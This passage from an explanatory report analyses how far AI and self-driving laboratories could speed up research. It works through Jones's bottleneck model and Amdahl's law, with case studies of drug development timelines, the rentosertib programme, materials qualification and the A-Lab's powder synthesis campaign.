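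The model starts with an outcome that somebody wants to improve, and the share of the work that one tool can do depends heavily on how broad that outcome is. If the outcome is the shape of one protein, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, does nearly all the work. If the outcome is survival from a certain cancer, the shape is only an early input. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) described a promising new protein or material as often the start of a research process rather than its end.

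The loop share, p, depends on the outcome in the same way. If a nanocrystal chemist only wants the brightest crystal in the search space, p is 1. If the chemist wants that crystal in a television, which takes three years of other work, the 14 days of experiments are about 1.3% of the project and the ceiling on the project's speedup is 1.01.

Reaching the outcome takes many different tasks. In a cancer project they run from identifying a mutation to testing compounds in cells, animals and people. Each task has an output, which depends on how many people or machines work on it and how good they are. The rate of progress is an average of these outputs, and the bottleneck parameter θ determines the kind of average:

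rate of progress ∝ [average of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

Different values of θ give familiar averages. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one becomes 100 times more productive.

| θ | Kind of average | Progress when one of two tasks improves 100-fold | Limit when it improves without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | None |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | None |
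| −1/2 | Between geometric and harmonic | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

The lower θ is, the less a surplus in one task can make up for a shortage in the other. Amdahl's law is the case θ = −1, because it is a harmonic average of speeds. The 1.98 also appears in the table of overall speedups, at a loop share of one half and a loop speedup of 100.

In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only some. "Machines" includes AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. Jones combines the productivity of all the machines into one index, M, which is again an average that depends on θ. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

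Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones uses the remaining third as the share that goes on machines. He then calculates that, with θ = −1, progress would be 2.25 times faster if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do.

But much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and equipment that AI doesn't replace. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast. Jones points out that this would still matter a great deal over time, because it would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and 150 years at that rate would make people about 50 times richer.

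### Why 2.25 and not 1.5

By Amdahl's law, if one step takes a third of a project's time, speeding up that step alone can make the whole project at most 1.5 times as fast. Jones gets 2.25 from the same third because the money saved on that step is spent on the others.

A hypothetical laboratory has a budget of $3 million a year and a project that takes 36 months. Machine tasks take 12 months and $1 million a year, and human tasks take 24 months and $2 million a year. (At θ = −1, a laboratory that divides its budget in the best way spends the same share of its money on a group of tasks as the group takes of the project's time.) If the machines become infinitely productive, the 12 months disappear and the project takes 24 months, which is the 1.5-fold speedup given by Amdahl's law. The laboratory can also spend the $1 million a year that paid for machines on hiring people. With 1.5 times as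 many people, the human tasks take 16 months, so the whole project is 2.25 times faster than it was originally.

The 1.44 is calculated the same way. AI tasks take 6 months and $500,000 a year. Without them, 30 months of work remain, and the budget for that work rises from $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The remaining work goes 1.2 times as fast, so the project takes 25 months instead of 36, a speedup of 1.44.

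Jones's result is more optimistic than Amdahl's law only because he lets extra money speed up the slow tasks. He assumes that 50% more spending on a task yields 50% more output from it. That is plausible for reading papers or preparing samples by hand, but not for a test that takes a fixed time, such as checking whether a crystal survives two years of use. Suppose that 12 of the 24 human months are waiting of this kind, and that waiting costs nothing. Then the extra spending shortens the other 12 months to 8, the project takes 20 months, and the speedup is 1.8.

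Some laboratories can't move the money, because the grant that bought the robots can't be spent on staff. Duplicated work, which MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for, would also make extra hiring less effective than Jones assumes. For a project with a lot of unavoidable waiting, 1.5 is the safer figure.

The role of money also explains the most striking difference between the two calculations. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. At θ = −1, he finds that this requires AI to take over about half of the research tasks that people now do. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup requires eliminating at least 90% of the project's time. In Jones's calculation, people do two-thirds of the work at the start. If AI takes over about 53% of that, and machines do all their work instantly, 32% of the original work remains. That alone makes the project about 3.2 times faster.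 The rest of the tenfold speedup comes from spending the entire budget on the remaining 32%, which puts 3.2 times as many people on it.

### What laboratory results contribute

Jones's formula separates how good machines are from how many tasks they do. The table gives the speedup in progress for combinations of the two. Jones reports the 2.25 and the 225, and the other entries come from using other values in his formula. The starting point is his example, in which machines do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending, and θ is −1.

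| How much better all machines become | They take over no more human tasks | They take over half of human tasks | They take over 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.8 | 59 |
| Infinitely | 2.25 | 9 | 225 |

Acceleration factors are evidence about the rows. They measure how well a machine does tasks that are already automated, such as picking the next recipe from a fixed search space. Even for the rows, they give only an upper bound, because the rows assume that every machine in research improves by the stated amount, and a better optimiser does not improve the x-ray machine.

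Measured acceleration factors are no evidence about the columns, which show the share of human tasks that machines take over. An acceleration factor compares two ways of doing the tasks that a self-driving laboratory takes over from people, such as choosing recipes and carrying samples. It would be the same whether those tasks made up 5% of the project or 50%. Once machines are good, this share matters more than further improvement in the machines. If machines are already six times better, making them 100 times better raises the speedup from 1.6 to 2.0, while letting them take over half of the human tasks raises it to 3.5.

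Jones suggests measuring the columns with the kind of test that AI developers already use. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, asks AI systems to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 gradable tasks. The best system in the original study could do 21% of them, though newer systems have probably passed that figure. A materials group could likewise break one finished project into tasks, record how long people took over each, and mark the ones that its machines could have done at lower cost. It could also estimate θ for its own field by varying the time it gives to each task and seeing how the result changes.

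Self-driving laboratories also bear on Amodei's forecast through the columns. His powerful AI would be near the bottom row. Jones concludes that such an AI still wouldn't speed up progress tenfold if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer and θ is −1.

Amodei could answer that an AI with access to a robotic laboratory isn't confined to a computer. Each physical task that robots learn to do under software control would move the AI towards the right of the table. On that view, a robot arm that crushes printed parts without supervision matters because it removes a human task, and whether it finds the toughest part 18 or 56 times sooner matters much less. Amodei's forecast also depends most on laboratory engineering here, because even a very intelligent AI needs a machine to crush the parts.

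### How strong the bottlenecks are

All of Jones's headline numbers use θ = −1, and they change considerably with other values. The first column below repeats his thought experiment, in which machines with a third of the spending become infinitely productive. The second assumes that AI does half of those tasks. The last gives the share of human tasks that AI would have to take over for a tenfold speedup, assuming it did both those tasks and everything machines do now infinitely well.

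| θ | Speedup, all machine tasks | Speedup, half of machine tasks | Human tasks to automate for a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 68% |
| −∞ | 1.5 | 1.2 | 85% |

The main evidence for −1 comes from an earlier study of research teams by Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019). As Jones describes it, they used a formula like the one above to estimate θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how results varied with the people on a team. θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

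This is good evidence that research has bottlenecks, but only indirect evidence about machines. Jones notes that the study varied the people and not the machines, and argues that the same principle applies. The estimate of θ may not carry over exactly. A strong colleague can help a weak one with their part of the work, which eases the bottleneck between them, but a robot that mixes powders can't help with a customer's durability test. That would put θ for machines below −1 and make the speedups smaller than Jones's. On the other hand, teams partly choose how to divide a project into tasks, and a team that gains a very good machine may redesign the project to rely on it more, which would raise θ. Nobody seems to have estimated θ by varying the machines in a laboratory.

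Jones also applies a simpler test by looking at what happened when machines became vastly better at one important task. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. He makes similar points about telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold, and about particle physics, where computing improved enormously while people kept a large share of the important tasks. New instruments can also create new tasks for people, such as interpreting the extra data.

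The test suggests strong bottlenecks, but it can't rule out that each discovery is harder than the last. In that case, faster tools might have helped a great deal and only just kept progress steady. Jones's model includes this effect as a separate parameter.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, presents a rival model with weaker bottlenecks. It divides research into four stages (choosing a question, having an idea, designing something and testing it) and multiplies their productivities. If AI doubles the productivity of every stage except testing, multiplying gives an eightfold gain, while a harmonic average gives a 1.6-fold gain.

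The gap is less contradictory than it looks because the success rates of a project's stages multiply, while their durations add. If a project has a 50% chance of getting through each of four stages, it succeeds one time in 16. Making three of the stages certain raises that eightfold, to one time in two. But if each stage takes a year, halving the time for three of them only shortens the project from four years to two and a half. A multiplicative model therefore suits questions about how many projects succeed, while Amdahl's law suits questions about how long a project takes.

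For materials, the choice between them depends partly on how the loop affects the later stages. Suppose each candidate takes 3 months of campaigns and then 12 months of durability testing, and one candidate in four passes. On average the project takes four rounds, or 60 months, and campaigns take up 20% of that time, so the ceiling is a speedup of 1.25. If the loop took no time and also found candidates that passed one time in two, the project would average two rounds of 12 months. That is a speedup of 2.5, which exceeds the ceiling because the loop has also reduced the amount of testing. A faster loop that only produced more candidates of the old quality would not reduce the testing.

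Oettl still expects testing to hold back drugs and computer chips, because it requires physical processes that AI can't repeat digitally. In software, AI can run through nearly all four stages thousands of times without any physical process. Jones similarly separates pure mathematics and software from drug development and particle physics. Self-driving laboratories fall between the two groups because their tests are physical, but machines can repeat the quick ones without a person.

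### When the fields are added together

Forecasts about science as a whole also need a way to combine fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an ordinary average, in which a fast field can make up for a stalled one. Jones thinks overall productivity growth depends more on the areas where technology advances slowly than on those where it advances quickly. He calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each project and slow fields then hold back the whole economy. Similarly, a person who is safe from cancer can still die of heart disease, so a long life depends on progress against many diseases.

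If one of two equally important fields becomes 100 times faster and the other stays at its old speed, the ordinary average speedup is 50.5 and the harmonic average is 1.98. The same facts about each field therefore make a century of technology in a decade easy to reach on the ordinary average and nearly out of reach on the harmonic one. The disagreement is partly about what progress means. An ordinary average is reasonable for counting discoveries. For living standards, which most people hope AI will improve, Jones's objection is strong, because more theorems can't make up for a shortage of food.

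### When ideas get harder to find

Jones's speedups apply at the moment the machines improve. How long they last depends on a parameter, φ, that describes how each advance affects the next. If φ is below zero, each advance makes the next one harder. For an outcome measured as a percentage growth rate, such as income per person or the number of transistors on a chip, a burst of progress fades whenever φ is below 1. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both the economy and chips.

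The effect on a forecast can be large. In the model, reaching any given level of technology takes a fixed total of research work, however quickly researchers do it. Suppose that research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep progress steady. The next ten years of ordinary progress then take as much work as 12.3 years at today's level of effort, and the next hundred take as much as 1,340. If AI made research ten times more productive overnight and effort kept growing by 4% a year, ten years of progress would take 1.2 years, a speedup of close to tenfold, but a hundred years of progress would take 46, a speedup of little more than twofold. To make a century of progress in a decade, research would have to become about 109 times more productive.

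Even if a speedup measured in one campaign carries over fully to the whole project, it is therefore weaker evidence about a century than about the next few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this in their 600-fold requirement, and they rely on AI continuing to improve and grow in number throughout the ten years. Jones's results are for a single jump. If the machines get better every year, that improvement works against the fading, and the result of his model depends on a forecast of the improvement.

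### When steps overlap

Amdahl's law assumes that steps follow one another, but real projects overlap them. A company may start designing a production line while the laboratory is still improving the recipe, and the order of the steps then matters as much as how long they take.

Suppose that the campaigns take 18 months and the production work takes another 18, but the production work starts at month 12. The project takes 30 months. If the campaigns took no time, the production work would still take 18 months, so the project would be 30/18, or 1.67, times faster. The loop share in the formula is therefore 0.4, because only the campaigns were under way for the first 12 of the 30 months. Adding up the two durations would make the campaigns half of the total and give a ceiling of 2, which is too high.

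In the extreme case, a two-year durability test runs alongside a one-year campaign to improve a different part of the product, so a faster campaign saves no time. Overlap can also make a fast loop more useful. If the loop delivers a good early candidate, the company can start production work on it sooner than it would have risked before.

Calculating the loop share accurately therefore requires a record of when each step started and finished, and which steps had to wait for which others. A list of durations is enough only for projects that do one step at a time.

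## How long each stage of research takes

Applying Amdahl's law requires the loop share of a real project, which is easiest to find in drug development. The dates of human trials and approvals are largely public, so researchers have measured how long those stages take many times. Fewer figures exist for the laboratory stages, and fewer still for materials.

### Thirteen and a half years for a drug

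A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a hit, a compound that affects the target in a laboratory test. They improve the hit into a lead, a compound worth developing, then optimise it until it is strong, selective and safe enough to test in animals. If it passes, Phase I trials check its safety in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether it works in patients and at what dose, and Phase III repeats the test in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

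Paul and colleagues (2010) estimated how long each stage takes, using data from 13 large drug companies and their own records at Eli Lilly. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020), a review of this literature, gives the estimates in months. The last two columns of the table roughly classify the stages based on the work each involves.

| Stage | Months | Can a self-driving laboratory do it? | What takes the time |
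|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 | Yes | Labour, some cell growth |
| Hit to lead | 18 | Yes | Labour, some cell growth |
| Lead optimisation | 24 | Mostly | Labour, cell growth, some animal tests |
| Preclinical (animal) tests | 12 | Barely | Waiting for effects in animals |
| Phase I | 18 | No | Recruiting and following people |
| Phase II | 30 | No | Recruiting and following patients |
| Phase III | 30 | No | Recruiting and following patients |
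| Submission to launch | 18 | No | Administration |

The stages add up to 162 months, or 13.5 years, and the first three take 54 months. If we generously assume that a self-driving laboratory can do all the work in those three, the loop share is one third for a drug that reaches the market. If the project instead ends when a compound has passed its animal tests, which is about as close as a drug gets to a validated laboratory result, the loop share is 82% (54 of 66 months).

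| Where the project ends | Loop share | Loop 6 times faster | Loop 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound has passed animal tests | 82% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Drug is on the market | 33% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the time is measured until a drug reaches the market, making the loop 100 times faster instead of 6 times faster raises the overall speedup by only 8%. Measuring only to the end of animal tests more than doubles the overall speedup with the slower loop and multiplies it by 3.5 with the faster one. Two companies with identical robots could therefore correctly report speedups of 5.3 and 1.5, the first measured to the end of animal tests and the second to market.

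Assuming the loop does everything in the first three stages overstates the possible speedup. Chemists have to build a test for the target before any robot can run it, and lead optimisation includes some animal work. If the loop replaces only half of the 54 months, the ceiling on the speedup falls from 5.5 to 1.7 for a compound that has passed animal tests, and from 1.5 to 1.2 for a drug on the market.

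### How good the durations are

The time from the first human study to approval is well established. Paul's figures for the three trial phases and the review add up to 8 years. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2020. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) found a median of about 8 years for drugs that won their first approval anywhere in the world between 2020 and 2024.

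The length of each phase is harder to pin down because companies often begin a new phase before the last one has closed. In a 2016 study by DiMasi and colleagues, the three phases lasted 33, 38 and 45 months on average, a total of 116, but the time from the first trial to the application for approval was only 81 months. Kimmitt and Vieira describe another set of figures from that study (19.8, 30.3 and 30.7 months) as gaps after each phase. Those figures add up to 80.8 months, the whole time from first trial to application, so they are almost certainly the intervals between the start of one step and the start of the next. Adding up phase lengths to find the loop share overstates how long the trials take and makes the ceiling too low.

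The evidence is weakest for the laboratory stages. Kimmitt and Vieira identify the shortage of figures for early discovery and animal testing as a research gap. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a paper on cancer drugs, gives exactly the same durations as Paul's model, so its figures more likely come from a shared source than from an independent measurement. As a partial check, DiMasi's team found an average of 31 months between first making a compound and first testing it in people, compared with 36 months for lead optimisation and animal tests in Paul's model. An earlier study had put that average at 52 months, so these durations also change over time.

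Only a large error in the estimate of discovery time would change the conclusion. If discovery took 9 years instead of 4.5, the ceiling for a drug on the market would be 2, and if it took 2.25 years, the ceiling would be 1.25. The range of clinical times matters about as much. Brown and colleagues found drugs that took under five years and others that took more than 20. The ceiling is 1.2 with 20 years of trials and review, and 2.2 for the fastest drug in their data, which took 2.7 years.

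### Clinical trials as a time limit

A tenfold speedup would cut the 13.5-year project to about 16 months. A trial that treats each patient for a year takes at least 12 months, and the median FDA review of a novel drug took 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Together, those two steps take almost 24 months, not counting the time needed to recruit patients.

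Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, was one of the fastest to reach approval, taking 984 days from its first human trial. If every drug moved at that pace and needed no time for discovery or animal tests, the 13.5 years from discovery to approval would fall to 2.7, a fivefold speedup.

Osimertinib received accelerated approval, though, which let it onto the market before the evidence was complete. Full approval came in March 2017, about four years after the first trial. Sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, took about 2.8 years, with its first two phases run as one continuous trial. According to Smith and colleagues, the FDA approved it because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, and required further trials afterwards. Tumours that shrink do so within months, so a trial can measure the effect quickly. The effect of a drug meant to slow a decline over years can't be measured as quickly unless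 researchers find an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome.

Fast regulatory routes also seem to help less than these cases imply. In Brown's analysis, clinical development was 3 years shorter (± 1.5) for drugs with accelerated approval, while priority review, which only shortens the regulator's reading time, had no measurable effect on the total. According to AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026), a study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that US drugs approved from 2021 to 2024 through fast routes took a median of 9.35 years, compared with 9.22 for the standard route. Both findings can be true because the newer study groups several fast routes together and measures time until an insurer covers the drug.

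Reimbursement is another possible end point, because patients can't use a drug on the market if they can't afford it. The median time to reimbursement was 9.3 years in the United States and 11.1 in France, and the US figure had risen slightly over the decade.

Amodei's forecast allows for delays like these because it covers all of medicine over five to ten years, and many drugs can go through trials at the same time. At Brown's median pace, a compound has to be ready for its first trial within about 20 months of the start to reach patients by year ten. Any number of compounds could meet that deadline if there were enough patients and hospitals to test them.

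Drugs that build on what earlier drugs revealed in patients are a harder case, because they must wait for those results. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, needed only 1,043 days of clinical development. It was the manufacturer's fourth approval for the disease, and each of the earlier products had spent more than 2,000 days in development. Brown and colleagues attribute the shorter time to the experience and reduced regulatory uncertainty gained from those products. Ten years is enough for one generation of drugs at the median pace, or perhaps three at elexacaftor's.

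#### Waiting and administration

The eight years include time that patients' bodies don't need. Business Wire reports that the intervals between trials took up 17 months of a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), they grew by 3 months in 2025, which makes about 20. The institute belongs to IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer blames late decisions, misaligned resources and teams that aren't ready for the next step. Although IQVIA sells help with these problems, the intervals are real.

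O'Dwyer also reports that the total length of clinical development, on a broader measure than Brown's, was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Eliminating the 20 months between trials would cut 10 years to 8.3, a speedup of 1.2. Enrolment, the other large item, took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Part of that time is labour, such as searching hospital records, which can be done faster. The rest is waiting, because the number of people with the disease is limited.

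Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, sees no effect yet of AI on the overall speed of drug development, but does report a difference in early success rates. In the latest three-year window, 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies got through Phase I, substantially more than comparable programmes without AI. Phase II success was about the same for both groups, and too few programmes had finished Phase III to compare. Roland also notes that the AI-enabled group is small, and that most of its programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew.

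A higher success rate reduces the number of compounds a company must test more than it reduces development time. In Paul's model, 54% of the compounds that enter Phase I pass it and 12% reach the market, so a company needs to test 8.6 compounds for each approved drug. If 75% passed Phase I and nothing else changed, it would need to test 6.2. Each successful drug would still spend eight years in trials and review, though a company that can only afford to test a few compounds at a time would get its first success sooner.

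### Rentosertib, from 18 months to 2030

The rentosertib programme is a real example of this arithmetic. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, is developing rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills most patients within a few years. According to the company's own account, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), software ranked possible targets using patient tissue data and published literature, and put a protein called TNIK first. A second program then generated molecules to fit TNIK.

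Chemists made and tested the most promising compounds. The first rounds produced strong inhibitors, but liver tissue broke them down too quickly and they barely dissolved. Lead optimisation fixed both problems. The work took about 18 months from target discovery to a preclinical candidate, the compound a company picks for full animal testing.

Paul's model allows 54 months for this, starting once the target is known, so the speedup is at least 3 on those figures. The comparison also favours Insilico because other groups had already published TNIK inhibitors and crystal structures of the protein, which gave its software a known pocket to aim at. The average project in Paul's data may not have had this advantage. The programme is evidence about AI-guided design rather than self-driving laboratories, since the software's role, according to the paper, was to choose the target and propose molecules.

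Assume that everything after the candidate takes as long as Paul's model allows:

| Where the clock stops | Typical project | Rentosertib | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical candidate | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 3 |
| Ready for human trials | 5.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 |
| On the market | 13.5 years | 10.5 years | 1.3 |

The trials have roughly matched that assumption. One of the two Phase I trials was registered in China in 2022, and the other tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the Phase IIa trial divided 71 patients in China among three dosing schedules and a placebo for up to 12 weeks.

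Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), dated 7 July, reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end of those 12 weeks. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because each group had only about 18 patients. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, the company skipped Phase IIb, the larger trial that often follows, and went straight to Phase III in China. Even so, Phase III began between three and a half and four and a half years after that 2022 registration, about the same as the 48 months in Paul's model for Phases I and II together.

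Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose on 9 September. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat each for 52 weeks, and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over the year. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval "under favorable conditions", which would put approval in 2029 or 2030.

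His estimate is close to what typical figures give. Enrolment takes 16.3 months at the 2025 industry average, treatment of the last patient takes 12, and a review at the FDA's median pace takes 11.7. That adds up to 40 months, or 3.3 years, not counting time to analyse the data or write the application. China's regulator may be faster or slower than the FDA, and recruitment for one disease can differ a lot from the average. But the trial's design requires the 12 months of treatment, because its main result is a yearly rate.

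If Insilico's software had found the target and the molecule overnight, rentosertib would have been ready 18 months earlier and the overall speedup would have been 1.5 instead of 1.3. The drug may still fail. In Paul's model, 70% of drugs that enter Phase III succeed and 91% of those reach the market, a combined chance of 64%.

### The 20 years for a new material

A new material goes through stages roughly like those of a drug. Researchers first make it and characterise it, which means measuring its structure and properties. Engineers then scale it up, working out how to make it by the tonne with consistent quality. Customers or safety bodies qualify it by checking that it will do its job for as long as the product lasts. After that, a manufacturer can sell it.

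People who write about materials often quote 10 to 20 years for the whole process. IFP and the Acceleration Consortium both give 20 years as an average, but neither cites a source, breaks the figure into stages, or says when the process begins and ends. It could begin at the first synthesis or the first paper, and end at the first sale or widespread use. If a material sat unused for eight years until somebody needed it, the average might include those years even though nobody was doing research. A faster laboratory could shorten them only by finding the use sooner.

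Without measurements of how long each stage takes, the best available calculation is hypothetical. Suppose laboratory research takes five years and the loop can replace four of them. The fifth is spent choosing the ingredients, building the measurement and confirming the result.

| Where the project ends | Loop share | Loop 6 times faster | Loop 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed in the laboratory after 5 years | 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
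| On the market after 10 years | 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| On the market after 20 years | 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

As with drugs, the end point matters more than the speed of the loop. The table also shows that the 20-year figure supports the argument for self-driving laboratories only if most of those years are spent trying recipes. If the research stage is the same length in both cases, a longer total means a lower ceiling on the overall speedup, because the extra years lie outside the laboratory.

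IFP's forecast of weeks or months covers only the research stage, so the first row applies to it. In this example, research would still take more than weeks, because the year of work outside the loop remains. The Acceleration Consortium's one-year forecast is much harder to meet, because it leaves at most a year for scale-up, qualification and finding a buyer.

Some of that work is labour that money can speed up, such as building a pilot plant. Some is administration, such as contracts and safety certificates, and some is waiting for ageing tests to finish. Ageing a thousand samples at once helps a laboratory choose among them but doesn't shorten the test. Researchers can age samples faster by raising the temperature, provided that heat wears the material out in the same way as ordinary use does.

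### Projects that are mostly loop

The maximum speedup is much higher when the material or chemical is already in use and the project only has to find a better way to make it. For example, a company that wants a higher yield from the reaction that produces a compound it already sells has a plant and customers. It needs only a list of settings from the laboratory, such as temperature, solvent and amount of catalyst.

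Suppose the chemists spend 5 days defining the search space, 60 days on experiments and 5 days confirming the best settings in the plant. The loop share is 86% and the ceiling is 7. A loop that is 6 times faster makes the project 3.5 times faster, and one that is 100 times faster makes it 6.6 times faster. Going from the first loop to the second nearly doubles the overall speedup, compared with an 8% gain in the drug example. The two end points are only five days apart, so it makes little difference which one a press release uses.

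Choosing reaction conditions also suits the software, which beat human experts in the online game run by Shields and colleagues. Large speedups are therefore plausible, but they depend on the last step, confirming the settings in the plant, staying short. If it took 60 days instead of 5, the maximum speedup would drop from 7 to 1.9. This step can be slow because reactions in a large tank heat and mix differently from those in a thin tube, and the Fast-Cat team spent a lot of time on it.

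Automating most of the work doesn't guarantee a fast loop. SAMPLE's robots could do almost all of the enzyme campaign, but shipping delays and breakdowns cancelled much of the speedup.

Formulation, the mixing of known ingredients into products such as shampoo, paint or ink, can be fast or slow depending on what must be measured. The ingredients are usually on the market already, so there is little to scale up. A shampoo maker can measure thickness within minutes, so a loop could try hundreds of mixtures in a week. Even with the same robots and readily available ingredients, a paint maker who wants a coating to last ten years outdoors needs years to measure its durability.

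## Making and measuring samples the loop was not built for

Many self-driving laboratories work with samples that are easy to mix and measure. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, by Oh, Fang and colleagues, describes two formats that suit automation. In one, a robot fills the wells of a plate so that many reactions run side by side. In the other, called flow chemistry, pumps push the ingredients through a tube, and an attached instrument measures the product as it passes.

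Thin films also fit this pattern. Ada, the laboratory that made palladium films, has a coater, a hot plate and measuring instruments arranged around one robot. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes compact systems like this as well suited to flow chemistry, thin films and polymers. Solid-state synthesis, in which chemists heat mixed powders until they react, usually needs separate stations with robots carrying samples between them. This setup costs more and requires more precise robots and more complicated software.

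### The execution gap

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, uses the term "execution gap" for the difference between the molecules AI can propose and those a laboratory can make and test. *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026) describes the best autonomous laboratories as "fenced-in explorers", which move quickly inside a well-defined search space but can only test what their equipment allows. Coley places sticky powders, thick liquids and sensitive intermediates (the half-finished molecules of a longer synthesis) outside those limits. He expects today's push-button systems to reach few of the molecules society most needs.

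As a graduate student he worked on a robotic platform that made drug molecules using reactions planned by AI, and he says it worked only within narrow boundaries. He compares AI-written recipes to the instructions children write in a school exercise for a robot making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, since both leave out details that a person would fill in without thinking.

Long syntheses are hard for robots even when each step is easy. Many molecules take months or years to make, and every step is another chance for something to jam or spill. If a robot completes 96% of its steps without help, it will finish a 5-step synthesis unaided 82% of the time, but a 20-step synthesis only 44% of the time. Most laboratory robots also cannot detect a mistake as it happens, according to Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*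 (2026), so a spill at step 3 of 20 can waste the remaining 17 steps. The LIRA module adds a camera-based check that lets the robot detect errors and adapt.

Measuring a sample can be as hard as making it. Coley points out that a successful reaction can still give an ambiguous result, citing the A-Lab, the powder laboratory in Berkeley.

### Seventeen days at the A-Lab

The A-Lab's first large campaign is the best-documented attempt to run a loop on powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) first reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. They have since corrected both the 41 and the 58.

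Powders are awkward to handle because they differ in density, hardness, particle size and how well they flow. The A-Lab avoids some of this difficulty by turning them into a slurry. A machine weighs out the ingredients and mixes them with ethanol and ceramic balls, a pipette moves the slurry into a crucible, and the ethanol evaporates before a robot loads the crucible into a furnace. After baking, another robot shakes the sample back into powder and spreads it out for an x-ray measurement.

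Little of this equipment worked off the shelf, so the team had to adapt the robots, furnaces and analysis tools. According to Berkeley Lab, they built the shaker from scratch. Sisson reports that they also attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. This work adds to the set-up time that a speedup per campaign has to make up for.

The baking takes most of a day. For a recipe at 1,000 °C, the furnace heats to 300 °C in about 2.3 hours, then to 1,000 °C in about 50 minutes. It holds that temperature for 4 hours and then cools. The x-ray scan takes 8 minutes. A loop that waited for each result before choosing the next experiment could complete at most three rounds a day.

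The A-Lab therefore bakes in batches, with up to eight samples in each of four furnaces. Samples in the same furnace must share a temperature, so the team gave each target one temperature, the average of those the software had proposed for the five most promising sets of ingredients. Batching saves time but prevents the loop from tuning each recipe separately. The samples were also baked for only 4 hours, and the team says that longer heating, with pauses to regrind the powder, could have made them purer.

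#### Targets, recipes and failures

The team also narrowed the search space to suit the machines. They started with compounds that appeared stable in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, but had no entry in the main database of experimentally known structures. They then excluded sulfides, compounds with toxic, radioactive or very rare elements, and several other groups, which left 432 candidates. From the 146 of these that should survive in air, they chose the ones whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

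For each target, software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. If none produced a sample that was more than half target material, a second program used the failures to propose new recipes. The laboratory tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day.

In the corrected paper, 30 of the 36 successful targets came from the initial recipes, which were based on published work, before the loop had learned anything. Learning from failures improved the yield for nine targets, and for six of those the initial recipes had produced none of the desired material. The campaign therefore shows the value of robots and a good library of old recipes more clearly than the value of the loop's choices. It had no reference strategy, and the paper reports a rate of more than two materials a day without comparing it with a chemist's time, so it gives neither an acceleration factor nor a loop speedup.

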